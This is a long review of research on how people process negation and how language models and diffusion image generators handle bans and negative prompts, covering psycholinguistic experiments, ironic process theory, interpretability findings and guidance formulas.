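### The two-step account

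Barbara Kaup and colleagues argue that people understand a negated sentence by imagining two situations. The reader of "The door was not open" first simulates an open door, kept separate from their mental representation of the world the text describes. They then shift their attention to the actual situation, a closed door. On this account, the mind doesn't need to represent the word "not", because the reader rejects the open door by leaving it out of the described world.

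Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan (2006), in *Processing negated sentences with contradictory predicates*, tested the second step. Students read a sentence and, after a delay, named the object in a picture as fast as they could. The picture always showed the object from the sentence, in either its actual state or the other one. After "The door was not open", for example, a closed door showed the actual state. The table gives average naming times for the 93 students in the analysis.

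| Delay | Sentence | Picture shows the actual state | Picture shows the other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 ms | Positive | 619 ms | 642 ms |
| 750 ms | Negated | 643 ms | 648 ms |
| 1,500 ms | Positive | 624 ms | 626 ms |
| 1,500 ms | Negated | 611 ms | 634 ms |

After a negated sentence, the closed door had a clear advantage only at the longer delay. Kaup and colleagues conclude that readers attend first to the open door and later to the closed one. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The crucial differences are about 23 ms, and different people did the task at each delay. The change between delays was statistically significant when analyzed across sentences, but narrowly missed significance when analyzed across people.

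This experiment also doesn't show the first step. At 750 ms, students named the open door no faster than the closed one. Kaup and colleagues think that some students were still imagining the open door while others had moved on to the closed one. For direct evidence, they rely on their earlier experiment, in which people read sentences such as "The elephant is not above the giraffe" and then saw a picture of the two animals. When the picture appeared immediately, people responded faster if it showed the elephant above the giraffe, the arrangement the sentence had denied. When it appeared after 1,500 ms, that advantage was gone.

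In Kaup, Yaxley and colleagues' *Experiential simulations of negated text information*, people read "There was no eagle in the sky" and then recognised an eagle faster with its wings spread than with its wings folded. This is consistent with readers imagining a flying eagle, but the result could also come from word association, because "eagle" and "sky" might together suggest a flying eagle whatever the rest of the sentence means. Brain recordings are open to the same two explanations. *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm* found that a picture shown 250 ms after a sentence produced a smaller N400 if the sentence had mentioned the pictured object, whether or not the object was negated. The N400 also depended on the negation and on whether the sentence was true, but only when the picture came 1,500 ms after the sentence.

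Critics of the two-step account accept that people often think of the denied situation but dispute the reason. Tian, Breheny and colleagues argue that a negated sentence without context suggests that somebody has raised the positive possibility. "The banana isn't peeled" sounds like an answer to "Is the banana peeled?", so the reader thinks of a peeled banana to guess what the conversation is about. If the same sentence answers "Which fruit isn't peeled?", the reader has little reason to imagine a peeled banana. On this view, thinking of the denied situation first depends on context and isn't a necessary part of understanding "not".

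Kaup and colleagues reply that speakers must have a reason for choosing "not open" over the simpler "closed". Often the reason is that somebody expected or wanted the door to be open, so the open door is part of the message. Both sides expect a reader to think of an open door when openness matters to the conversation. They disagree about whether a reader can ever understand "not open" without thinking of an open door, and the scuba-diving sentences suggest that readers sometimes can.

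In more recent brain imaging, described in Neuroscience News' *How ‘Not’ Changes Everything*, brain activity for negated adjectives at first resembled activity for the same adjectives without "not", but was weaker. The "not" reduced the adjective's meaning without inverting it, which fits everyday language, where "not bad" usually means something less than "good". This finding complicates the idea of a switch from one situation to its opposite.

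### Whether "no" makes a word less accessible

MacDonald and Just (1989) had people read sentences such as "Almost every weekend, Mary bakes some bread but no cookies" and then immediately recognise or read out a single word. People responded more slowly to "cookies" than to "bread". The negation seemed to make "cookies" less accessible right away, whereas on the two-step account people would be thinking of cookies at that point.

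Kaup's later work suggested that the word "no" may not cause the disadvantage for negated words. In the sentence about Mary, the bread exists and the cookies don't. When Kaup used sentences such as "Elisabeth burns the letters but not the photographs", where the negated things are the ones that survive, the disadvantage disappeared. In *Effects of Negation and Situational Presence on the Accessibility of Text Information*, Kaup and Zwaan (2003) had people read stories that mentioned a colour. After 500 ms, the accessibility of the colour word depended on the grammar of the sentence, but after 1,500 ms it depended on whether the colour was present in the scene.

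The meaning of a negated word often stays active for a while. In one experiment by Giora and colleagues, "The instrument was not sharp" made people quicker to recognise "piercing", just as "The instrument was sharp" did. Deutsch found that "no war" made unpleasant words such as "disease" easier to process, as "war" did. Hasson and Glucksberg tested metaphors such as "My lawyer is not a shark" and found that "vicious" was easier to recognise up to half a second after people read the sentence, but not after a second and a half.

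Giora (2007), in *Negation in Context*, objects to the common assumption that negation is an instruction to delete a concept. Speakers often deny something and keep talking about it, and a listener who had erased it would lose track of the conversation. MacDonald and Just's result is compatible with this objection because they compared a negated word with another word in the same sentence. "Cookies" could have been less accessible than "bread" and still more accessible than if nobody had mentioned cookies.

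### Opposites and tags

Some negations point to one alternative, as "not tidy" points to "messy", but English has no common word for someone who is not romantic. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, proposed that people handle the two kinds differently. They can replace "not tidy" with "messy", and so think of messy behaviour. With "not romantic", they have to store the idea of a romantic person with a mental tag marking it as false, and they can forget the tag.

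They tested this in Hebrew with 12 pairs of opposites and 12 traits that have no ready opposite. In a preliminary test, more than 80% of people named the same opposite for each trait in the pairs. For each of the other traits, more than 80% either could not think of an opposite or just added "not". In the main experiment, people read a description such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and judged whether a behaviour fitted it. About 95% of their answers were correct, so they understood the negations.

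How quickly people judged behaviour depended on the kind of trait. After "not tidy", they were faster to judge behaviour that fitted the description than behaviour that contradicted it, as they were after positive descriptions. After "not romantic", they were faster to judge behaviour that contradicted the description, such as a romantic gesture.

Five minutes later, Mayo and colleagues gave a surprise memory test. People forgot the "not" in 38% of the negated traits without an opposite, remembering "responsible" where they had read "not responsible". They did so for only 14% of the negated traits with an opposite. General forgetfulness can't explain the 38%, because people who had read "responsible" wrongly remembered "not responsible" only 6% of the time.

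The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of traits contain different words, which may differ in more than whether they have opposites. When Mayo and colleagues sorted the traits from their first experiment in the same way, they found no difference, but they could sort only seven traits. The judgments also took long enough that people might have briefly imagined a tidy Tom before settling on a messy one, so the results don't contradict the two-step account. Having an opposite also doesn't eliminate the delay that negation causes. Dudschig and Kaup, in *Can We Prepare to Negate?*, note that people remain slower with negated statements even when only one alternative is possible.

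Denying that something was there can also leave a false memory of it. Fiedler and colleagues showed people a video of an apartment and asked about objects that weren't in it. People correctly answered that there was no hat rack, for example, but after 20 minutes some remembered having seen one. They made this mistake more often with objects they had been asked about than with other absent objects. Since the question named the hat rack, naming it, rather than denying it, may have caused the false memory. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) found that negating something can instead impair people's memory of it.

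### Instructions not to make a movement

Ironic process theory, which holds that people who try to avoid something have to keep checking for it, should apply to movements as well as thoughts. In *The Putt and the Pendulum*, Wegner, Ansfield and Pilloff (1998) asked novice golfers to putt a ball to a spot but not past it. Golfers who also had to remember a six-digit number overshot more. In a similar test with a handheld pendulum, people were more likely to make the forbidden movement when they had a mental or physical load. They also tended to make it more when they could watch the pendulum, which fits the idea that checking for the error helps cause it.

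A load might simply make people clumsier, though, so that an anxious or distracted player misses more often in every direction, including the forbidden one. Woodman, Barlow and Gorgulu (2015) counted forbidden misses separately from other misses in experiments on hockey penalties and darts, and found that anxious players got worse specifically at avoiding the forbidden kind. This is better evidence for an ironic error than the putting result, but the experiments compared calm and anxious players who all had the same ban. They show that anxiety makes a ban less effective, not that players would do better without one.

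*Implicit overcompensation* tests a rival to ironic process theory, the hypothesis that people told not to do something overcorrect. In one of its experiments, 48 golfers were told to make a putt and on no account leave it short. Ironic process theory predicts that a mental load will make more putts fall short, the error the instruction forbade. If people overcorrect, their putts should go too far with or without a load.

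Few studies have examined such errors so far. *A systematic review of ironic effects of motor task performance under pressure* (2023) identified 24 studies across 25 years of research.

### Practising "no" and planning not to

If people are slow to process "not", practice might help. Gawronski, Deutsch and colleagues (2008) tested this with stereotypes in *When “Just Say No” is not enough*. Earlier training programmes had people both reject stereotypes and affirm their opposites, so nobody knew which part worked. When Gawronski and colleagues separated the two, affirming the opposite weakened people's automatic stereotypes, while repeatedly rejecting the stereotype strengthened them.

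A later experiment in *Just say no! (and mean it)* found no such backfire. People who practised answering "No" to prejudiced pairings showed no significant change in automatic prejudice, while people who answered "That's wrong" showed a significant decrease. "That's wrong" offers no alternative, so a negation can be effective without one. Unlike a bare "No", though, it gives a reason for the rejection.

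The nearest human equivalent to a standing ban in a prompt is probably a plan of the form "if this happens, then I will do that", which psychologists call an implementation intention. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting One's Mind on Action*, describes a teacher whose student keeps making outrageous requests. The teacher can plan not to get upset, plan to answer in a friendly way, or plan to ignore the request. Gollwitzer reports that the plan with "not" tends to be less effective than the other two.

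In a study of snacking, *Planning what not to eat*, Adriaanse, van Oosten and colleagues (2011) had people plan not to give in to an unhealthy habit in a particular situation. They expected the plan to strengthen the mental link between the situation and the habit, because rehearsing "if I am bored, then I will not eat crisps" pairs boredom with crisps each time. The results supported this prediction.

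Plans that name a replacement did better. In Adriaanse, Gollwitzer and colleagues' *Breaking Habits With Implementation Intentions* (2011), such a plan meant that the old response no longer had an advantage over the new one in coming to mind first. The plan therefore doesn't erase the habit, and a person still has to choose the new response, such as eating an apple instead of crisps.

### Context and alternatives together

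In experiments on both understanding and action, people generally handle negation better when the context gives a reason for it or when they have something specific to put in place of what it excludes. These two conditions often occur together. In the star-and-plus task, "not above" means "below" only because the pictures show no other arrangement. Kroll and Corrigan (1981) kept the same sentences but added some pictures with the symbols side by side, so "not above" no longer had a single alternative. Fewer people then worked out the actual arrangement directly, and more went back to checking the positive statement and reversing the answer.

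## How far the human findings carry over to models

The comparison between language models and people who can't stop thinking of a white bear usually rests on a short argument:

1. People who try not to think of something think of it more.
2. This happens because they have to keep it in mind in order to avoid it.
3. A model under a ban also has to represent the target.
4. The model will therefore produce the target more.

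Trying to suppress a thought backfires in people only in some cases. In the meta-analyses, people who try to avoid a thought usually have it less often than people who concentrate on it. A demanding second task reverses this in a handful of comparisons, and the rebound after suppression ends may not exist.

The explanation in the second step is plausible, since nobody can avoid a thought without some record of what it is. But that record may not cause the lapses. When Wallaert and colleagues told students who were remembering a long number that they could think of the bear if they needed to, the lapses fell by almost half, even though those students still had to know which thought to avoid.

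The claim that models represent the target has the best support, though it is nearly trivial when the prompt names the target. Even so, the representation can be very weak, as it was in Gemma 3.

The argument fails at the last step, because a model must represent the target even to obey the ban. Under a ban, Gemma kept every forbidden word out of most of its Taboo descriptions, so any representation of those words usually didn't lead the model to write them. It is also unclear whether "more" means more than in the absent condition or more than in the mentioned condition.

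The human findings would carry over only if models shared the mechanism by which keeping track of a forbidden thought leads to lapses. Better evidence about people wouldn't show whether they do. If measurements showed that banning something makes models produce it more often, that conclusion wouldn't depend on the white bear experiments. The human research is useful for suggesting what to measure.

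### Monitors, effort and memory

Some parts of the human account have a counterpart that researchers can measure in a model, while others have none.

| Part of the human account | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| A record of what to avoid | Information about the target in the hidden states |
| Turning to something else | Components that make alternative words more likely |
| A monitor that searches for lapses | Attention to the target's name, but no known component that searches for violations and so causes them |
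| Effort that a second task uses up | None, though long text can weaken a ban |
| A process that continues after the task | None, only the text of the conversation |
| Resentment of the prohibition | None that anyone has measured |

Ironic process theory depends on a monitor that is separate from the effort to think of other things. A language model can read the target's name again each time it produces a token, but reading a name is not the same as checking for it. Mann and colleagues mention a candidate for such a monitor, an attention head in GPT-2 Small that performs "copy suppression", lowering the probability of words that the model would otherwise repeat from earlier in the text. This head detects and suppresses a word in one operation, whereas in Wegner's theory the search for a thought makes it easier to bring to mind.

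The most suggestive evidence for a monitor comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They gave a small Qwen model a question together with its answer, and asked for the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Some prompts added an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end. They then measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token:

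dependence on the answer = average of [H(next token given question and reasoning so far) − H(next token given question, answer and reasoning so far)]

H is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. On a rescaled version of this measure, dependence rose from 47.5 without the ban to 52.5 with it. Overlap with the answer's wording fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2.

Both prompts contained the answer, so its presence in the prompt cannot explain the rise. Peng and colleagues attribute the rise to ironic monitoring, but they didn't test for a monitor. Successful avoidance could produce the same result, because a writer who has to avoid an answer chooses words partly based on what the answer is. The ban also made the answer's own words slightly less common, whereas a white bear effect would have made them more common.

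Models that reason before they answer can check in words whether they are obeying a ban. In the Taboo experiment, reasoning made bans fail less often for gpt-oss-20b. If checking for a forbidden word made a model more likely to use it, reasoning should have made bans fail more often, although nobody established how much of the reasoning consisted of checking.

Models also don't tire, and a second task doesn't use up a limited supply of effort. Long text can still weaken a ban by competing with it for attention. In Wegner's theory, cognitive load doesn't impair the monitor, the process that searches for the unwanted thought, whereas long text can weaken the influence of both "do not" and the name that follows it. If both lose their influence, the model should return to its usual habits, which would break a ban on bullet points but wouldn't make it write about polar bears.

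Models most clearly resemble people in turning to an alternative when something is negated. *How Language Models Process Negation* identified two mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One suppresses concepts related to the negated phrase. The other, which is more prominent, builds a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" makes liquids and solids more likely. People similarly seem to replace "not tidy" with "messy".

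Models resemble people less closely in how they choose a replacement. Someone who replaces "not tidy" with "messy" chooses "messy" because it is the opposite of "tidy". In Gemma 3, however, Yoon and colleagues found neurons that promote a few favourite answers within a category, such as Paris among capital cities, largely regardless of which answer the question excludes. The 12-billion-parameter version changed its answer to a negated question 53.2% of the time when its favourite was some other answer than the excluded one, but only 34.2% of the time when its favourite was the excluded answer.

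Yoon and colleagues argue more broadly that people recall the original answer and use it to work out what to exclude, while models only suppress it. This goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't test people on their questions, and human experiments disagree about whether readers need to start from the positive version of a negative sentence.

### The same sentences for people and models

A few researchers have given models the materials from human experiments. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, used the robin sentences that Fischler and colleagues used in 1983 to test whether BERT gave a higher probability to the true ending or the false one. Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability for every positive sentence and for none of the negated ones. For example, both rated "bird" as more likely than "tree" after "A robin is not a".

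BERT therefore made the same mistake that the N400 had seemed to show in people. The parallel extends to the more natural sentences from Nieuwland and Kuperberg. The larger BERT always preferred the true ending for negated sentences that people might really say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", but never for the unnatural ones.

These results come from only a few sentences of each kind, and Ettinger doubts that naturalness explains them. Statements like the one about smokers are probably just more common in BERT's training text. The model's top predictions for the end of that sentence included both "easy" and "difficult", which does not suggest that it handles "isn't" reliably.

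Studies of people face a similar problem, so the human pattern that BERT seems to match is unsettled. Farshchi (2026) notes that an earlier finding of smaller N400s for predictable endings in negated sentences could reflect word association instead of the negation. The University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation* reports that "not" had no effect on the N400, even in a word-guessing task where the negation was useful.

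The similarity also covers only the first half-second of reading. People whose early brain response ignores the "not" still press the correct button, whereas BERT's preference for "bird" is its final answer. The experiment tests the understanding of negation rather than obedience to a ban, because BERT fills in blanks instead of following instructions.

Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, argued that the original set of 18 sentence pairs was too small to be reliable. They built two sets of about 750 pairs each and measured how often adding "not" changed a model's top prediction. For the larger BERT, the rate was 33.3% on the original pairs, 53.5% on one new set and 40.3% on the other. GPT-3's top prediction changed every time.

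This doesn't overturn Ettinger's result, because a changed guess can still be wrong. A model that answers "bird" to "A robin is a" and "robin" to "A robin is not a" would count as sensitive to negation. The measure also looks fragile, since one version of the T5 model scored 44.0% on one new set and 0% on the other.

Other researchers compare brain responses with a model's surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

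surprisal = −log P(word given the words before it)

*Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3's surprisal explained the size of people's N400s better than the other measures tested, including similarity in meaning. But *On the Limits of LLM Surprisal as a Functional Explanation* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) used data from three German experiments and found that simple word association contaminates surprisal, especially in smaller models, and that surprisal explains only part of the N400 effects. A match between a model's surprisal and the N400 might therefore mean only that both respond to associated words.

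Neither study focused on negation. A more direct test would compare a current model's surprisal with N400s or reading times for the robin and smoker sentences, but no one appears to have published one.

One memory experiment points away from rebound. People who correctly answer "no" to a question about a detail sometimes remember the event less well than people who correctly answer "yes". *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (Capuano, Boschert and Kaup, 2025) tested for this effect in chatbots, which read a story about two students, judged whether statements about it were true, did a coding task and then had to recall the story.

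In about 40 conversations, ChatGPT-3.5 left out more of the facts that had appeared in a "no" question. The difference was only about one percentage point in GPT-4o mini, just short of statistical significance, and there was no difference in Llama 3 70B. These two newer models recalled almost everything, which left little room for a difference.

This is forgetting only in a loose sense, because the story normally stays in a chatbot's context, where the model can read it again. The effect is also relative, since it compares denied facts with confirmed ones. Llama was worst at recalling facts that nobody had asked about, which suggests that mentioning a fact helps recall, whether the answer is yes or no.

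### The case for the analogy and the case against it

The best argument for the analogy is that the white bear problem is one of control, which any similar system would face. People and language models both produce words partly by association, and any ban they are given in words has to mention the target. Both need a record of the target to comply, and that record may influence what they produce whenever control is weak. Distraction makes suppression harder for people, much as long conversations weaken bans in models. Peng and colleagues' result also fits, since the hidden answer influenced the reasoning more while appearing less in the text.

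The case against the analogy is stronger, because human and model failures occur with different targets. The white bear effect is surprising because people rarely think of white bears unprompted. Bans on models fail most often when the target is already the obvious thing to write, as happened with Qwen. If a ban makes an unlikely word more frequent, naming the word may be enough to explain the increase.

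A person trying to break a habit is a closer parallel to a language model given a negative instruction. In the snacking experiments, boredom already made people think of crisps before they were told to plan not to eat any, just as a question about the capital of France makes "Paris" likely before a model is told not to say it. The analogy is even weaker for image generators, because captions seldom mention what is missing, whereas people grow up hearing "no".

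### Telling the explanations apart

Four explanations for failed bans make different predictions. More than one can be true, so tests need to show how much each contributes.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic monitoring | Forbidding a word raises it more than naming it does, especially during a second task | Forbidding and naming left about the same trace in Claude; no clear test with a second task |
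| Priming by mention | Naming a word raises it even without a ban | Supported, but the increases are often too small to affect the output |
| A habit stronger than the ban | Failures increase with the target's usual probability, and strengthening the suppression reduces them | Supported in Qwen and Gemma |
| Too few training examples of absence | Adding accurate negated examples reduces failures more than adding other examples does | Partly supported in CLIP |

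The habit explanation has the best support because researchers have also intervened on the mechanism. When Gemma gave the same answer after a question was negated, the changes that normally produce a different answer were present but weak. When the negation did change Gemma's answer, one attention head's attention to words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain", dropped from 36.3% to 8.6%. When Gemma repeated itself, the drop was smaller, from 38.1% to 17.2%. Yoon and colleagues then doubled the negation's effect on selected neurons, and the model stopped repeating its answer in about 41% of the failed cases.

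*How Language Models Process Negation* instead attributes the failures to late attention layers that promote simple shortcuts over a correct result from other components. Disabling attention in those layers greatly improved accuracy. The two studies differ on whether the correction is too weak or is overridden, but both explain the failures without a monitor.

True rebound in a model remains untested. Neither Mann and colleagues nor Ramnauth and Scassellati lift the ban. A proper test would need three conversations that end with the same request, such as a description of the Arctic. The first would ban mentions of polar bears for several replies and then lift all restrictions. The second would mention polar bears in passing without banning them, and the third would never mention them. All three would need the same sentence lifting restrictions, and that sentence should not name polar bears,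 because "you may now mention polar bears" could itself prompt the model to mention them.

If the ban itself, and not just the mention of polar bears, caused a rebound, the bears would come up more often in the first conversation than in either of the others.

Unlike with people, researchers could delete the ban from the conversation and keep only the replies that the model wrote under it. The mentions of seals and sea ice in those replies might act like the reminders that Wang and colleagues blame for rebound in people. A model could then show a rebound without having anything like Wegner's monitor.

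## Trials of negative prompts and guidance in image generators

Text encoders represent the word "without" poorly, but many image generators give users another way to exclude something. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking Stable Diffusion for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache", which almost always produces a mustache. The usual remedy is to leave the mustache out of the main prompt and type "a mustache" into the negative prompt box.

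### How guidance works

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had a diffusion model's network predict the noise twice at each step, once without the prompt (e0) and once with it (ec), and combined the two predictions:

combined prediction = e0 + w(ec − e0)

The guidance weight w controls how strongly the program applies the difference that the prompt makes. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the result is ec, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's influence. In Ho and Salimans's version of the formula, the weight is one lower. One network can make both predictions because it trains without the caption some of the time. Leaving out 10% or 20% of captions worked better than leaving out half.

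The formula has a meaning in terms of probabilities. If z is the noisy picture and σ the amount of noise, the network's prediction is approximately −σ times the gradient of log P(z), the direction in which pictures become more probable. The difference between the two predictions is therefore:

ec − e0 ≈ −σ × gradient of [log P(z given prompt) − log P(z)]

By Bayes' rule, the expression in brackets equals log P(prompt given z) minus a constant, and the constant has no gradient. So the difference points toward pictures that fit the prompt better, and guidance favours pictures in proportion to:

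P(z) × P(prompt given z)^w

With w = 3, a picture that fits the prompt twice as well gets eight times the weight instead of twice the weight. Ho and Salimans caution that a network's predictions don't generally correspond to any exact probability of this kind, so the derivation explains the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

Strong guidance can also make generated pictures, as a set, less like real ones. In a test on small pictures, raising w from 1 to 5 increased a score for clearly recognisable objects from 54 to 260. But the distance between the sets of generated and real pictures rose from 1.8 to 26, partly because the generated pictures became less varied. That distance was lowest at w = 1.1.

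### What a negative prompt changes

Ordinary guidance already steers away from something, namely what the model would draw with no prompt. A negative prompt replaces e0 with en, the network's prediction for the unwanted text:

combined prediction = en + w(ec − en)

The same reasoning as before shows that this favours pictures in proportion to:

P(z given prompt)^w ÷ P(z given negative prompt)^(w − 1)

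Guidance steers the generator toward pictures that are much more likely under the main prompt than under the negative one. When the guidance weight w is 1, the generator runs without guidance. The negative prompt's term then drops out of the formula, so the negative prompt has no effect.

A simplified example shows why the two text boxes behave so differently. Suppose a prediction contained only two numbers, one for how strongly a step pushes the picture toward a desk and one for how strongly it pushes the picture toward a lamp. Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, none of which stands for an object. All the numbers here are invented, and w is 3.

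| Main prompt | Negative prompt | ec | e0 or en | Combined (desk, lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a desk" | None | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (3, 1.5) |
| "a desk without a lamp" | None | (1, 0.7) | (0, 0) | (3, 2.1) |
| "a desk" | "lamp" | (1, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (3, −0.5) |
| "a desk without a lamp" | "lamp" | (1, 0.7) | (0, 1) | (3, 0.1) |

In the first row, the lamp has a value of 0.5 before guidance because desks often have lamps. Adding "without a lamp" raises it to 0.7, since the encoder mostly registers the lamp, and guidance then triples it to 2.1. Putting "lamp" in the negative box gives 1 + 3 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.5, which pushes the picture away from lamps. The last row suggests that someone who uses the negative box should also delete the negative instruction from the main prompt, because it adds back some of what the negative prompt removes.

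Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, measured how often the method works. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2 from captions in six datasets, had the vision-language model GPT-4V list the objects in them, and then generated the pictures again with one of those objects as a negative prompt. The object was gone in 63% of cases according to GPT-4V and in 80% according to human judges. (The paper's caption swaps these rates with those of a second method, but the ratio it reports between them fits only this reading.)

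When Gautam and colleagues put the negation in the main prompt, by contrast, their annotators still saw the target in 87% of pictures. The two studies used different generators and prompts, so the difference doesn't measure how much better the negative prompt box works, but it is large enough to make the box a sensible first choice where one exists.

### Negative prompts act late

Ban and colleagues also tracked which part of the picture each word influenced during the 30 denoising steps. In one example, "glasses" settled on a woman's face within the first four steps when it was in the main prompt, but not until the eighth when it was the negative prompt. The network makes its predictions for the two prompts separately from the same noisy picture, so a negative prompt can't act on a face until the main prompt has started to produce one. Across ten pairs of prompts, negative nouns had their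 strongest effect at about step 5, while the effect of adjectives such as "ugly" levelled off at about step 10.

Ban and colleagues think negative prompts remove objects by cancellation. Once the predictions from the positive and negative prompts contain the same object in the same place, subtracting one from the other erases it. If the negative prompt begins to act on the object too late, little is left to cancel. In one failure, a potted plant stayed in the picture because the negative prompt began to act on that corner only at step 8, when the plant was almost fully formed.

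Using a negative prompt only at the start can even create the object in the prompt. Ban and colleagues show two examples in which the object was absent without a negative prompt but appeared when they applied one for the first few steps and then removed it. In one, using "glasses" as the negative prompt for the first three steps put glasses in the final picture.

In their explanation, subtracting the pattern of a tower from a plain sky leaves a tower-shaped mark, just as adding it would, and the main prediction then starts to turn that mark into a tower. Predictions at consecutive steps are also up to 99.5% similar, so this tendency continues after the negative prompt stops. Measurements on five pairs of prompts confirmed that a negative prompt strengthens the object in the main prediction.

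This fits the definition of rebound better than anything researchers have found in language models, because the object appears after suppression ends and would not have appeared without it. But the cause looks nothing like a mental monitor, and two examples don't show how common the effect is. Later descriptions tend to leave out the timing. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025), for instance, summarises the finding as negative prompts paradoxically generating the content they were meant to avoid, although in Ban and colleagues' examples the object stayed out when the negative prompt was left on.

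The delay suggests starting the negative prompt later, once the object to be removed has begun to appear. When Ban and colleagues started at step 1, removing an object took about ten steps of negative prompting, but when they started at step 6, it took about four. Starting after step 11 was too late. They settled on applying the negative prompt from step 5 to step 15. GPT-4V judged the resulting pictures closer to the original than those from ordinary negative prompting in 83% of comparisons, and people did so in 88%. But the shorter treatment removed the object less often. GPT-4V judged the object removed in 54% of cases, compared with 63% for ordinary negative prompting, and people judged it removed in 65%, compared with 80%.

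### When the two prompts overlap

A negative prompt can also remove things the user asked for. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2023) shows pictures that lost a requested armchair, crown or horse because the negative prompt mentioned it too. If the two prompts were identical, ec and en would be equal and guidance would have no difference to amplify.

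Part of the difficulty is that excluding something doesn't specify a picture. *Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020) notes that negation alone produces chaotic textures, which do satisfy the request to leave the concept out. It therefore pairs each excluded concept with a wanted one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, adapted this idea to diffusion models, pointing out that the negation of "dark" could be "bright" or could be random noise. Their formula keeps the prediction without a prompt as its starting point:

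combined prediction = e0 + w(ec − en)

This ties the result to realistic pictures in general, but it doesn't solve the problem of overlap. Liu and colleagues' main results are also about combining several wanted things in one picture, so they provide little evidence of how well the formula excludes anything.

Armandpour and colleagues' method, Perp-Neg, subtracts only the part of the negative prompt that the main prompt doesn't share. Let p = ec − e0 be what the main prompt adds and q = en − e0 what the negative prompt adds. Then:

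combined prediction = e0 + w × p − v × [q − (p·q ÷ |p|²) × p]

Here v is the weight of the negative prompt, p·q is the sum of the products of matching numbers in p and q, and |p|² is the same sum for p with itself. The bracketed expression is the part of q perpendicular to p, so subtracting it can't reduce the component in the main prompt's direction.

Suppose the main prompt is "a desk" and the negative prompt is "a desk with a lamp", with an invented value of en = (0.8, 1). An ordinary negative prompt with w = 3 is equivalent to giving q a weight of 2, so v is also 2.

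| Method | Combined (desk, lamp) |
|---|---|
| No negative prompt | (3, 1.5) |
| Ordinary negative prompt | (1.4, −0.5) |
| Composable diffusion | (0.6, −1.5) |
| Perp-Neg | (3.5, 0.5) |

The ordinary negative prompt removes the lamp but halves the push toward a desk. Composable diffusion pushes even harder against the lamp but leaves little of the desk. Perp-Neg keeps the desk but only weakens the lamp, because it also preserves the faint lamp that the prompt "a desk" introduced. A higher v would remove what remains of the lamp.

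Stable Diffusion tends to draw animals from the front, whatever view the prompt specifies, and Armandpour and colleagues tested Perp-Neg on this problem. They requested side and back views of pandas, lions and peacocks, used the other views as negative prompts, and counted the realistic pictures that showed the requested view.

| Method | Side view | Back view |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 42.0% | 14.6% |
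| Composable-style negation | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Perp-Neg | 73.1% | 40.4% |

"A panda, side view" and "a panda, front view" both describe a panda, so subtracting one from the other is a severe test of overlap. Subtracting the second prompt without any correction gave worse results than not subtracting it, and often damaged the animal or made it vanish. However, the second row uses composable-style subtraction, which can be harsher than the ordinary negative prompt box, and the researchers themselves judged the pictures.

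The choice of negative prompt also mattered. For back views, excluding the side view worked better than excluding the front view, perhaps because the generator was already unlikely to draw the front. For side views, excluding the front worked better than excluding the back. A negative prompt seems most useful when it names the mistake the generator would otherwise make, which may not be the one a person would guess. *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024) similarly argues that a good negative prompt has to suit the model's internal representation, which may differ from a person's.

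### Oversteering

Even an unrelated negative prompt can change a picture. Koulischer and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2 for an English breakfast and used "the view of a skyline" as the negative prompt. The program altered details including a teacup, even though there was no skyline to remove.

This happens because an ordinary negative prompt applies a fixed weight at every step, whether or not the target is forming. In Koulischer and colleagues' analysis, a fixed weight λ favours pictures in proportion to P(z) ÷ P(target given z)^λ. Suppose one picture has a 1% chance of containing a lamp and another a 0.01% chance. With λ = 1, the formula favours the second by a factor of 100, although neither is likely to contain a lamp. P(z) × [1 − P(target given z)] would better suit a user who only wants to avoid lamps, because it treats the two pictures almost equally.

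Working out the guidance for that second expression gives their method, dynamic negative guidance:

combined prediction = e0 − λ(en − e0), where λ = λ0 × P(target given z) ÷ [1 − P(target given z)]

The constant λ0 sets the overall strength. If the target has a 1% chance of being in the picture, the weight is about a hundredth of λ0. At 50% it equals λ0, and at 90% it is nine times λ0. After each step, the program updates its estimate of this chance by checking whether the picture has moved closer to what the network predicted with the negative prompt or without it. When the user also has a main prompt, ec replaces e0.

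In tests on CIFAR10, a collection of small labelled photographs, the task was to stop a model from producing one class of object. Among settings that produced very few forbidden pictures, the method preserved quality and variety better than ordinary negative prompting for all four classes shown. It also beat Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that adjusts the strength of negative guidance separately for each part of the picture.

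The evidence from Stable Diffusion is much more limited, coming from only five prompts. Each was chosen to produce an object it didn't name, such as an egg for "English breakfast". Dynamic guidance changed the pictures very little when the negative prompt was unrelated, as intended. When the negative prompt was related, it changed them about as much as ordinary guidance did, but Koulischer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the objects had disappeared.

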